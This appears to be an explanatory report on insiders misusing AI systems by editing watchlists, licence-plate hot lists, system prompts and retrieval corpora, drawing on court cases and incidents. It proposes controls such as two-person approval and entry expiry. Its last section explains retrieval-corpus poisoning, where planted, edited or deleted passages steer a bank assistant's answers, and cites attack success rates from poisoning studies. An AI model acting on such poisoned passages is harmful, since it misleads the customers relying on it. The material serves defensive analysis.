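# Insider misuse of AI systems through watchlists, reference databases and system prompts

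## The parts of an AI system that can be changed without touching the model

Insider misuse of an AI system means using legitimate access for a purpose other than the one the organisation granted it for. A police officer might look up an ex-partner's car, or a shop manager might ban a customer out of spite, and neither needs any technical skill. Ordinary staff at police forces, shops and companies change parts of their AI systems as part of their job, such as the list of faces or number plates that cameras check for, the documents a chatbot draws on, and the instructions that set how it behaves. The model itself, which is what most people mean by "the AI", can stay as its maker shipped it.

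Live facial recognition compares people's faces with a watchlist as they pass a camera. It is a good first example because, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) set out in detail how London's Metropolitan Police use it. Officers choose images of the people they are looking for, and the software turns each face into a set of numbers, called a biometric template. Cameras film the street, and the software makes a template of each passing face and scores how similar it is to those on the list. A score above a pre-set number, the match threshold, produces an alert, and a trained officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to act. If there is no alert, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once. According to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security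 and liberty* (2026), the police say this has helped them arrest around 2,500 wanted people since the start of 2024.

The list can change while the cameras, software and threshold stay the same. If it names 500 people wanted by the courts on Monday and 500 people who have filed complaints against the police on Tuesday, the software will find the second group as reliably as the first, given photographs of the same quality. A laboratory would measure the same accuracy on both days.

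Something close to this has happened in a private building. *Inquiry Into Dolan's Use of Facial Recognition Ends in Slap on Wrist* (Rubinstein and Kilgannon, 2026) reports that James Dolan, the owner of Madison Square Garden in New York, used facial recognition to bar scores of people he deemed enemies. In a television interview quoted in *The Power of Exclusion*, a New York University law journal article, Dolan defended face matching as "just technology" and said the real issue was the Garden's policy of keeping out lawyers who were suing it until their cases were over. He was right on the narrow point that the software was just technology, since it would work the same way for a police force hunting a murderer.

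In February 2024 the software matched Shaun Thompson, the community worker who brought the London case, with his brother, who was on the police list. Officers doubted the match, but they still made Thompson prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. This was an accuracy failure that a better matcher would have prevented. At Madison Square Garden, a better matcher would have kept out more lawyers.

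### The terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A reference database is any stored set of records that an AI system compares its input with or draws on. A watchlist is a reference database of people or vehicles whose appearance triggers an alert. A watchlist of number plates is called a hot list and is used by licence-plate readers, which are camera systems that read number plates and store where and when each was seen.

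In a language model system, the counterparts to the list are the system prompt, which is the set of instructions an operator places ahead of every conversation, and the retrieval corpus, which is the collection of documents from which the model receives passages before it answers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the example of an invented bank whose assistant answers mortgage questions. The bank's engineers write the assistant's prompts and connect it to a product catalogue, where it looks up current rates and eligibility rules. Anyone who edits the prompts or the catalogue changes what the bank's customers hear about mortgages without changing the model's weights.

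An insider is a person with legitimate access to a system, from a clerk to the head of the organisation, so Dolan counts as one. An audit log records who did what in a system, and when. A tamper-evident log is designed so that a reviewer can detect later alteration or deletion, though it may not prevent either.

### What insiders do

Some insiders add or remove a record. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), drawing on a police report and dashboard video, reported that a Florida sheriff's deputy put a young actress on the watchlist of a licence-plate tool called Guardian and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her. He was arrested in March 2026, and his lawyer declined to comment. Nothing in the account suggests that the plate reader misread anything. When an officer takes a friend off a list, there is no alert, no stop and nobody likely to complain or sue, which may be why nearly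 all the publicly known cases are additions and searches.

An insider can also change an instruction. For example, a sales manager at a bank could add one line to the system prompt telling the assistant to bring up the most profitable mortgage first. Thousands of customers would then get slightly worse advice, and none of them could see the line. Similarly, an insider could lower a face recognition system's match threshold, which is a single number, and the system would then raise alerts on weaker resemblances for everyone who walks past.

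Some insiders only run searches, which changes nothing in the system. Prosecutors in Milwaukee allege that a police officer, Josue Ayala, searched the city's licence-plate readers 179 times in about two months to follow a woman he was dating and her former partner, according to International Business Times UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. Kilmer (2026) reports in *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* that he faces one count of misdemeanour misconduct in public office. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American public-interest law firm, describes a Georgia police chief who tracked his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. It has collected well over 100 incidents of plate-reader abuse, though that total includes wrongful stops as well as insider misuse.

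### Why access control lets these people through

Ordinary access control checks whether users are who they claim to be and whether their role permits a given action on a given record. It doesn't check why they want to perform that action. According to prosecutors, Ayala was a real officer with a valid login, his role permitted plate searches, and the plates were in the database, so the system allowed 179 searches, as its rules required.

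Some systems include a reason field, where the user states why they are making a search or a change. Ayala entered "investigation" every time, though the charging document records no active investigation tied to either plate. A reason field that accepts any entry records what the user typed but doesn't stop them from giving a false reason.

Tighter permissions help by reducing the number of people who can misuse a system. If forty people can edit a watchlist and only four need to, restricting access to those four removes most of the potential misusers. But those four can still misuse their access, and sometimes the person who grants permissions is the one who abuses them. In Kansas, a police chief lost his job after a state certification body alleged that he had tracked his former partner through the department's plate readers. At Madison Square Garden, the list carried out the owner's own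 policy, so no permission system would have flagged the staff who enforced it.

### An inventory of the editable parts

Anyone securing such a system should first list the parts that can be changed and, for each one, record who can change it, how widely one edit applies, how quickly it takes effect and what trace it leaves. Speed and trace need closer attention because they determine whether a reviewer has any chance of catching a bad edit.

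These systems are mostly getting faster. Facewatch runs a shared system that British retailers use to recognise suspected shoplifters. In July 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would soon alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper walks into a store. At that speed, any check on whether the person belongs on the list has to happen before the entry goes live. People may learn they are on such a list only when it affects them. A London woman who was listed after a dispute over 39p worth of paracetamol found out when staff at a Home Bargains shop asked her to leave (Boffey, 2025, *Shopper put on facial recognition list after row over 39p tablets*).

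Deleting a watchlist quickly protects the people on it, but can also leave less evidence of who was listed than one would expect. Metropolitan Police policy requires officers to delete each watchlist as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours at the latest. Computer Weekly reports that they build the list less than 24 hours before a deployment. Unless the force has kept a copy, a reviewer who asks in June who was on a list in March has to rely on the written application for the deployment and the logs that officers must keep of its planning and execution. Whether these would expose a single improper name depends on how much detail the officers put in them.

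The table describes common arrangements, and products differ. An operator should fill in the same columns for its own system.

| Editable part | Who can edit it | People one edit reaches | How quickly it acts | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist | Officers preparing a deployment; shop staff or the vendor; on some plate readers, a single officer | The person listed, plus anyone the system mistakes for them | At the next camera that catches them; in shops, police alerts within seconds, on the plan Stan reports | An entry record, if the product keeps one, and the alerts; the Metropolitan Police delete the list itself within 24 hours |
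| Retrieval corpus | Whoever maintains the documents, often staff with no technical role | Everyone whose question brings up the edited passage | Once the system re-indexes the document, from seconds to a day or so | Version history, if the document store has it; users rarely see which version shaped an answer |
| System prompt | Engineers, product managers, sometimes an outside vendor | Everyone who uses the assistant afterwards | Usually from the next conversation | Often scattered across configuration files, deployment logs and email, as Ojewale and colleagues found |
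| Match threshold | The system's operator or the vendor's engineers | Everyone who passes the camera | From the next face | One changed number in the settings, and a shift in how many alerts appear |
| User permissions | Administrators and whoever can give them orders | One account, and through it everyone that account can search for or list | At once, or at the next login | An administrator's log entry, if there is one; everything the account does later looks authorised |

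User permissions differ from the other parts in that changing them harms nobody directly. The change makes a later act count as authorized, so a reviewer who works backwards from a harmful search may never find the permission change that allowed it.

### What a test of the model can cover

Whether the London system raises an alert depends on the model's weights, the watchlist, the threshold and the face being checked. Someone testing the matcher before release has the weights but must supply a list of test subjects, a threshold, and photographs or volunteers. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had their technology tested with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Such tests measure how often the software finds people who are on a list and how often it wrongly picks out people who are not. They cannot cover the list the operator will use, which does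 not exist yet, and they do not measure whether the people on a list belong there.

The watchlist has some effect on accuracy. A longer list gives each passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it, and poor photographs produce more wrong matches. *Rule 7 examples*, from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, advises that when a shopper complains of misidentification, the store should consider reviewing its match threshold and deleting the watchlist entry if the enrolled photo is poor. If an operator lowers the threshold after buying the system, it no longer runs under the conditions in which the laboratory measured its accuracy. Checking the quality of the list may not reveal an entry added out of spite, because that entry can have an excellent photograph.

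When a watchlist is at fault, vendors tend to point out that the model is not. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports that after a man wrongly accused of shoplifting at a B&M store complained, both the retailer and Facewatch blamed "human error" and not the technology. They may well be right, but that is little comfort to the man, who said he could not have proved his innocence if he had come back after the store deleted its footage, three days later.

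Language models have the same problem. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, that test outcomes may depend substantially on how the surrounding system is configured. They want every evaluation report to document the system version and environment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors need automated monitoring of configuration drift, meaning unannounced changes to settings. Such monitoring would probably catch the line the bank manager added, since a system prompt should change rarely and for a stated reason. It would help far less with a watchlist, which changes routinely. A monitor might report forty additions on an ordinary day with no indication that the deputy added one of them,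 an actress, because of her looks.

### Whether anyone has neglected these parts

AI safety research has largely neglected this kind of misuse. The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus sorted research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release, and the 2026 edition adds society's resilience to harm. It covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes narrow systems. Its example is a self-driving car, but face matchers and plate readers are excluded for the same reason. It gives priority to misuse that is mostly by outside users, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual abuse imagery and the modification of models whose weights anyone can download. A passage on system safety does list insider threats among the things a critical system should keep working despite. Company safety frameworks have a similar gap. They tie decisions to risk thresholds,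 which developers often define by model evaluations, as Bengio and colleagues note, and adding an entry to a watchlist would not push a model over such a threshold.

The literature that does discuss insiders deals with other threats. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) has a section on employees and contractors who might misuse, steal or maliciously modify a developer's internal models. This risk is serious, and the section reports that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders. But it concerns models at the companies that build them, not organisations that buy AI systems, such as a police force with a plate reader. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), the insider is the AI system itself, acting against the organisation that deployed it.

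There are exceptions. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to treat prompts and retrieval indexes as versioned assets, with every change attributable to a person and a time, a proposal that closely matches the inventory above. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus lists least privilege (giving each agent only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability among its principles for AI agents. Those principles would cover much of what this section describes if applied to the people who edit an agent's documents and instructions.

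The charge looks much weaker outside AI research, at least for lists. English judges still cite *Malone v United Kingdom*, a telephone-tapping case that the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1984, for the rule that people must be able to foresee how the state will use such powers. Claimants eventually won two later cases about police records. One concerned stored fingerprints and DNA, and the other, *Catt*, concerned an "extremism database" that held notes on demonstrations attended by a man who had taken no part in any disorder. In 2020, in *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's rules on live facial recognition inadequate, partly because they did not settle who could go on a watchlist. One category, "other persons where intelligence is required", left too much to the individual officer.

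Police policies are now much more specific. The British Transport Police (2026) search for people wanted by the police or the courts, or suspected of posing a risk of harm to themselves or others. The Metropolitan Police list their categories for each type of deployment, and most of these went unchallenged in the April 2026 case. Holgate and Farbey concluded that the force's clear chain of command was far from arbitrariness, which English law describes as decision by "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". An appeal against the ruling is planned, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*.

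So the law has developed rules on who may go on a police list, but it offers less on officers who knowingly break them. The judges were deciding whether the written policy left too much room for malice. They were not asked to decide whether a malicious officer could get round the policy, or whether anyone would notice.

The right to privacy that these cases rest on restrains public authorities, and the Garden is a private business. New York investigated Dolan's list through its State Liquor Authority, on the ground that beverage laws oblige licensed venues to admit the general public. Shops in Britain and New Zealand are subject to data protection rules, and the woman with the paracetamol has made a complaint about her data. There is little comparable case law for system prompts and retrieval corpora. Ojewale and colleagues point to Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires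 providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. That is a start, but it is far less developed than the forty years of judgments on police powers and police files.

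## Controlling who is put on a watchlist

Rules about who may go on a watchlist only help if someone checks each name against them, because nothing later in the process will catch an improper entry. Matching software treats every entry alike, and the accuracy figures that police forces publish hardly change when an officer adds an improper name.

### From a face to an alert

The software compares each passing face separately with every entry on the list, so with a list of 17,000 people it makes 17,000 comparisons for each passer-by in a moment. It does this only in what the Metropolitan Police call the zone of recognition, the part of the camera's view where pictures are clear enough to use. If no score passes the threshold, the software blurs the person's face on the operator's screen. Under force policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention, but officers should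 generally go and speak to the person.

Every comparison carries a small chance, p, of a false match. If the watchlist has N entries, a passer-by who is not on it has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^N of triggering an alert, which is almost exactly N × p when p is tiny. This is the false alert rate. Holgate and Farbey report that when the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's software in 2023 with the threshold at 0.6, the rate was 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the list and 1 in 60,000 with 1,000. Both results give a p of 1 in 60 million.

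If 100,000 people walk past a camera, software with a 10,000-entry watchlist makes a billion comparisons and produces about 17 false alerts. With 17,000 entries, close to what the force uses now, it produces about 28. If an officer adds his ex-wife to the longer list, the expected number of false alerts rises by 0.0017. Her entry would cause an average of one false alert for roughly every 60 million people who walked past. Chance alone would move the total of 28 up or down by about five from one crowd to the next. Even adding the 500 complainants imagined earlier would raise the expected total by less than one.

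If the system correctly flags the ex-wife when she walks past, the force would count that as a true alert, so her entry would very slightly raise the system's measured accuracy.

The one-in-60-million figure is an average over pairs of people who are mostly unrelated. Shaun Thompson's face matched his brother's photograph, and the chance of a match must be far higher for brothers. So anyone who lists a person out of spite also raises the odds that police will stop that person's relatives.

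### Tested rates and street records

Essex Police commissioned a test of their own system, which uses software from a different maker. The results, reported by Biometric Update, scale with list size in the same way.

| Force and list size | Tested false alert rate | False alerts expected per 100,000 passers-by | Implied chance per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 1,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1.7 | 1 in 60 million |
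| Metropolitan Police, 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 17 | 1 in 60 million |
| Essex Police, 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 103 million |
| Essex Police, 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 1 in 103 million |

The Metropolitan Police have a much lower false alert rate than this on the street. They kept the threshold at 0.6 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for two weeks in July, and have used 0.64 since 25 July that year. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the false alert rate in the force's 2025 report as 0.0003 per cent of more than three million faces, or about 1 in 300,000. The rate has since stayed about the same. The force's log of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), shows 13 confirmed false alerts among roughly four million faces from January to August, compared with the more than one thousand expected at the laboratory's rate.

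The higher threshold presumably explains much of the gap. The street figures also depend on officers deciding which alerts were false, and their log contains mistakes. For Streatham on 13 July, it lists six alerts but accounts for only four.

Eight of the ten false alerts in the 2025 report involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. How surprising the imbalance is depends on the racial makeup of the people who walked past the cameras.

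Errors can also be counted as a share of alerts. From January to early September 2024, 2.1 per cent of alerts were false, which was one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The share of alerts is so much larger because hardly anyone who walks past is on the list. That share is the more useful number for an officer deciding how hard to press someone who says there has been a mistake.

Most entries never produce an alert. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, analysed 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The watchlists averaged 15,537 names, and a typical deployment identified 0.06 per cent of them, or about nine people. An improper entry that produces no alert for months therefore looks like nearly every proper one.

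Police forces choose whether to use long watchlists. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records a watchlist of 9,233 names in the city centre on 12 December 2025 and one of 2,734 at a shopping precinct in Pendleton the next day. In London, watchlists in 2026 have mostly held between 17,000 and 18,700 names wherever the cameras were used.

A low false alert rate doesn't show that a watchlist is useful. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The Metropolitan Police have a much better record. Their *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 arrests in a year, and more than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence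 against women and girls.

The London log records which alerts ended with no action, and that column could help someone looking for improper entries. Around Notting Hill on 30 and 31 August 2026, the cameras produced 221 alerts, of which all but one or two were correct, and 76 ended with no action. An alert can end that way for a good reason, such as when a man under a court order turns out to be obeying it. But an alert for an officer's ex-wife would also end with no action, because there would be nothing to arrest her for. A reviewer who can't read 18,000 names could read 76 and ask why each person was on the list.

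### What the courts ask of a police list

In *Bridges*, the 2020 South Wales case, the Court of Appeal accepted criteria that an outsider could check, such as whether the police suspected a person of an offence or a court had issued a warrant. It objected to the open-ended intelligence category and to the lack of any criteria for where the cameras could go. The legal test, which English courts take from European human rights law, is whether the scope of a power depends in practice on the will of the people using it.

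The court required little beyond that. Bridges's lawyers had argued for limiting watchlists to serious criminals at large and for specifying where the images could come from, but neither the Court of Appeal nor the court below thought either requirement necessary. Bridges also lost on the harm to himself, because the judges thought a scan had a negligible effect on someone who was neither listed nor stopped.

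The Metropolitan Police rewrote their policy in September 2024, after Thompson and Silkie Carlo had sued. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group Carlo runs, says the force dropped broad categories covering people at "risk of harm", "victims" and "associates" of others on the list. The "associates" category was the most open to abuse, since nearly everyone is an associate of somebody. Officers may still list a victim of serious crime if specific intelligence places that person near the cameras and an investigation or the victim's safety requires it.

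For a crime hotspot, the most common kind of deployment, officers may now list:

- people the local command suspects of the types of offence that mark out that hotspot
- people the force suspects of serious crime
- people wanted by the courts
- people under certain court orders whose breach would justify arrest
- offenders under joint supervision by several agencies to protect the public

The offence types range from terrorism to theft and immigration offences, so these categories cover a great many people. But each category depends on a fact that someone else can check, which is why the policy survived the legal challenge. In April 2026 the judges, Holgate and Farbey, said that nobody had challenged, or could challenge, the clarity of the categories for protecting events and infrastructure or for acting on specific intelligence. The dispute was mostly about where the cameras could go, and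 the judges found that the policy limited this enough too.

The judges left a lot undecided, partly because the claimants asked them to decide so little. William Page, a law teacher writing on the blog Inforrm, points out that the court never considered whether the police needed facial recognition, whether any particular deployment was proportionate, or how the policy should apply to permanent cameras like those in Croydon. The claimants barely argued racial discrimination, and the judges rejected the point on what they called thin submissions. The judges also refused to examine how officers used the policy day to day, because the claim was about its wording.

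The judges reasoned that if a list can locate some people in an area, adding others with no connection to the area does not intrude any further on innocent passers-by. That is almost exactly right for a single name, which adds 0.0017 false alerts per 100,000 people at the laboratory's rate. But adding 7,000 names at that rate would produce about 12 more false alerts per 100,000 people, though far fewer at the force's current threshold. The judges' reasoning also does not consider innocent people who are on the list.

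The claimants noticed that some lists from 2023 and 2024 were exactly the same size. They argued that the police were reusing one list at different places in the hope that somebody on it would pass by. The judges agreed that lists of 10,000 to 17,000 names were unlikely to match in length by coincidence and that the force may have used the same list twice. They drew no legal conclusion, because the claimants had not pleaded the point.

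The 2026 log makes the coincidence look less remarkable. When the force deploys at two hotspots on the same day, the lists usually differ by a few dozen names or fewer. There were about a hundred such days by early September, so chance alone should produce a few exact ties, and there are three. The small size of the usual gap is more striking than the ties. If local suspects made up much of each list, the lists for Ilford and Harrow would probably have differed by more than the nine names recorded on 6 January. The similar sizes suggest that most of the list is the same across London, though they can't prove that the contents overlap.

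The repeated list size of 17,348 is harder to explain. The log shows it for Edmonton Green on 4 March, when other lists were about that long, and again for Leyton on 14 April and for both Forest Gate and Marble Arch on 3 June, when the lists on the days before and after were 400 to 500 names longer. The repeats may be typing errors, or somebody may have loaded an old file, in which case people who had since dealt with their warrants would still have triggered alerts. The policy requires deletion within 24 hours, so no old file should exist, but the published size is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Later sections cover ways of proving what was on a list without publishing it.

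The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the ruling "a significant and important victory for public safety" in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Thompson wants to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the appeal. The force also paid Thompson a settlement over the 2024 stop, which took place under the old policy. The new policy may soon change, since the force put it under annual review and expected to publish updated documents by March 2026.

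### From a category to a name

Even when a watchlist category is lawful, somebody has to decide that a particular person falls into it. In London an officer applies in writing for each deployment, and a senior authorising officer decides whether to approve it. The application covers the location, the main types of offence and the effect on people's rights. This is a serious check on where and why police use the cameras, but it can't do much to check who is on the list, because nobody will read 17,000 names before signing.

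Lists of that length almost certainly come from searches of existing police records. An insider can therefore get someone onto a list by falsifying the record that the search draws on, for example by marking the person as wanted, or by adding a photograph by hand. A force can prevent most improper manual additions by having the software refuse any entry that isn't linked to a live warrant, court order or crime number. The software has to check the entry against the system that holds the warrant, because an officer can easily type "investigation" into a reason field but can't so easily create a false warrant in the court's records.

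A two-person rule, under which a second person must approve an entry before it takes effect, makes sense for names without a warrant or court order. Two people could probably check the additions in a morning, especially if software had already cleared those with a valid warrant. On 13 and 14 May 2026 the four London lists had 17,568, 17,551, 17,585 and 17,594 names. The real turnover is higher than the differences between these totals, because additions and removals cancel out.

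New York's police don't scan crowds, but their controls on facial recognition searches are a useful comparison. According to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a detective with a picture of an unknown person must send it to a specialist unit with a case or complaint number. An investigator there confirms that the request fits a short list of authorised purposes before running the search. Other investigators and a supervisor then review any possible match. Only the unit's investigators have access to the software, and they lose it when they change jobs.

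The person with a motive to misuse the system therefore can't run the search himself. A detective could still attach a stranger's photograph to a real case number, and the request might pass because the reviewers mostly check whether two faces match. But he would have to deceive a colleague in another unit and leave a false request in a case file, which is much harder than typing a license plate into a search box.

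The source of the images also matters. New York's comparison photographs come only from arrests and parole, and exclude arrests whose records the courts have sealed. To search any other collection, investigators need approval in the specific case from the Chief of Department, the Chief of Detectives and the Deputy Commissioner of Intelligence and Counterterrorism. A rule like this stops an officer from loading a picture from somebody's Instagram account. A shop takes the picture from its own cameras, so only the word of its staff links the picture to an offence.

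### Expiry, notice and removal

Short-lived entries limit the damage from all kinds of mistake. If a police force rebuilds its list from source records every day, a person whose warrant the court has withdrawn drops off without having to ask. An officer who adds a name by hand has to add it again the next day, which gives colleagues another chance to notice. Permanent lists would otherwise keep growing, so each entry needs an expiry date, and renewing it should require the same approval as adding a new one.

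Police can hardly warn a suspect that he is on a watchlist. A shop has no such reason for secrecy, since it wants the person to stay away, yet shoppers tend to find out while they are in the store. Byron Long found out this way in 2025, when B&M staff in Cardiff wrongly accused him of having stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Biometric Update reports that he denied it and that staff checked the camera footage, which showed he had paid for what he bought, £7 worth of cat treats. B&M and Facewatch put the accusation down to human error. The store offered him a £25 voucher, which he turned down, and his record was removed from the system.

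Staff could have watched the same footage before they put him on the list. Nobody seems to have acted out of malice, and the case came to light only because Long objected while the recording still existed. Requiring a second member of staff to watch the clip and see an unpaid item before approving the entry would have prevented the mistake. This check takes a few minutes per entry, which a shop may find burdensome, but Facewatch counted 49,372 alerts in October 2025 alone, and each one sends staff towards someone.

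The public seems to assume that this kind of check already takes place. In a YouGov survey of 2,133 adults for Facewatch, 69.5 per cent supported using facial recognition to identify repeat offenders, and 67 per cent supported systems that keep only images of known offenders. Long was treated as a known offender until someone looked at the footage. Members of the Biometrics Institute, an industry body, have agreed that they need to address how watchlists are governed.

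### Officers who break the rules

In one simple case, a Florida deputy used a hot list to track an actress's car. Local 10 News' *Keys deputy misused official databases to pursue woman he met on set* bases its account on the warrant. Lamar Roman met her on 3 February 2026 while working security on a television set. He looked her up in the state's driver database and added her number plate to the hot list, which, as 404 Media's *Footage Shows Cop Stalking Woman He Met on a TV Set* explains, would notify him in real time whenever a camera read it. A camera read the plate on 19 February, and Roman pulled her over. When she asked how he had known it was her, he reminded her that he had said he would find her.

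He never logged the stop, and his car's camera recorded it without sound because he didn't have his microphone. Investigators interviewed him on 4 March and he admitted it. The woman did not want to press charges, but the sheriff's office fired and arrested him anyway, on a charge of accessing a computer without authority. Local 10 News does not report who first raised the alarm. It seems unlikely that the hot list revealed the misuse, since it had worked as intended.

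Roman told investigators that he knew it was wrong as he did it. He could also have known the consequences of getting caught, since the previous November a court had sentenced another former deputy from the same office to three years for using police systems to pass information to her boyfriend. As far as the accounts show, no colleague had to approve the entry, and the system did not require a case number. Either requirement would probably have stopped something so impulsive. Making entries expire overnight might also have stopped it, depending on when in those sixteen days he entered the plate. These controls would not prevent private searches of plate data, which need no list entry.

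In Los Angeles, officers allegedly made the false entries during their ordinary work. Police there filled in cards after street stops, and details from the cards could put a person into CalGang, a database of supposed gang members that forces across California shared. CalGang involved no cameras or matching software, but it was a reference database with the same weakness. Early in 2019, a mother received a letter saying police had identified her son as a gang member. She complained, and a supervisor found that the officer's paperwork did not match body-camera video. The department widened its inquiry, and in 2020 prosecutors charged six officers with falsifying records.

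Those charges were accusations, but the letter was valuable whether or not a court convicted anyone. California law requires the police to notify people, or a child's parents, before adding them to a shared gang database. The officer's supervisors already had the cards and the video, but one of them compared the two only because a letter had gone to someone outside the department.

Requiring a second person's approval might have prevented less misuse in Los Angeles than in Florida. A supervisor who approves a card sees what the officer wrote, and a false card looks just like a true one. The approver needs evidence that the officer didn't write, such as the video, and has to check it at least some of the time.

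### When the owner of the list orders the abuse

All the controls described so far assume that the organisation wants its rules followed. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan used a Covid-risk phone app against bank depositors. Several rural banks had frozen withdrawals in April, and in June depositors who travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest found that their health codes on the app had turned red. A red code barred its holder from public transport and most buildings.

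Some depositors got a red code without going to Zhengzhou, after scanning a code that others had sent them online. By comparing notes, depositors worked out that the red codes were tied to the bank accounts and had nothing to do with infection. After a national outcry, the city's Communist Party disciplinary commission announced that officials had decided without authorisation to give red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of the officials. A two-person rule would not have prevented this, since more than one official took part. The victims uncovered the misuse because there were many of them, they already knew one another, and each could see the colour on their own phone.

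The owner of Madison Square Garden hid very little about its watchlist. The company wrote to law firms that were suing it to say that their lawyers could not come in. The wider public learned of the list in late 2022, when security staff at Radio City Music Hall, another of its venues, turned away a lawyer who had come with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. Her firm was suing a restaurant that the company owned, and she said she had no part in the case. Because the list enforced the owner's own policy, any correction had to come from outside the company. The liquor regulator's inquiry ended in a mild punishment, Rubinstein and Kilgannon reported.

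Police forces face more outside scrutiny. In London, senior officers command each deployment and an internal technology board oversees the programme. This protects well against a rogue constable, but the board answers to the force's own management. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited the use of facial recognition at five forces. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*).

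Computer Weekly noted that the regulator gave no detail on how the forces judge necessity and proportionality when they build their watchlists. If a chief constable wanted protesters on the list, officers would first have to judge whether this was necessary and proportionate, and those officers work under the chief constable.

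## Controlling what goes into a retrieval corpus

A bad passage in a retrieval corpus, such as the documents behind the bank's mortgage assistant described earlier, can mislead everyone who asks about its subject, whereas an improper watchlist entry mostly harms the person on the list.

### How a passage reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first cuts each document into short passages. An embedding model, which is separate from the language model that writes the answers, turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages on similar topics get similar vectors. When a customer asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software scores every passage by comparing its vector with the question's. A common score is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths,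 which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The few highest-scoring passages then go to the language model with the question and the operator's instructions, as Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG systems.

The score measures closeness of topic, and a false passage can score as well as a true one.

Suppose a customer with a £100,000 fixed-rate mortgage asks what it would cost to pay off £20,000 early. The bank's corpus has five passages, and the system passes the three highest-scoring ones to the model. The scores here are made up.

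| Passage | Score | Reaches the model | After someone edits B | After someone deletes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "You can repay 10 per cent of a fixed-rate mortgage each year free of charge." | 0.91 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: "Above that limit, we charge 3 per cent of the extra amount." | 0.88 | Yes | Yes, with "1 per cent" | Gone |
| C: "You can make an overpayment in the app or by phone." | 0.74 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
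| D: "Pay off as much as you like, with no charges." (an old leaflet) | 0.71 | No | No | Yes |
| E: "Our branches open at 9.30." | 0.22 | No | No | No |

With the original corpus, the first £10,000 is free and the other £10,000 costs 3 per cent, so the answer is £300. If an insider changes the 3 to a 1, the score hardly changes and the answer becomes £100. If the insider deletes B instead, the old leaflet moves up to third place, and the model may well tell the customer that there is nothing to pay. A careful model might notice that A and D disagree. The insider who deletes B has written nothing false, and the leaflet is a genuine bank document that nobody removed because it had never ranked high enough to affect an answer.

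An insider could also leave B unchanged and add long passages about overpayments that outrank it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a way to keep a legitimate exclusion clause from reaching the model, and names insiders among the people who might plant such documents.

### Experiments with planted documents

The best-known early result is *PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou and colleagues. For each target question, they planted five texts in a database of about 2.7 million clean texts. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system gave the wrong answer they had chosen 97 per cent of the time. The size of the corpus offered little protection because the model reads only the top few passages retrieved.

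*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that earlier poisoning attacks work only when the system retrieves more planted texts than correct ones. The paper's own attack needs only one planted document. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) give that attack's reported success rate as 86 to 98 per cent.

Newer models resist planted documents somewhat better, but not reliably. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) ran five one-document attacks on eight models, with 100 questions from each of three sets. It kept only questions that the system answered correctly from a clean corpus, and each planted text was at most 100 words long. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model tested, gave the wrong answer in 29 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the attack and the question set. The most effective attack on it presented the wrong answer as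 a recent update. This weakness will be hard to train away, because a bank wants its assistant to accept updates. Larger models may not be safer either. *InceptionRAG* (2026) misled a Gemini Flash model 88 per cent of the time and the much smaller Llama-2-7B 46 per cent.

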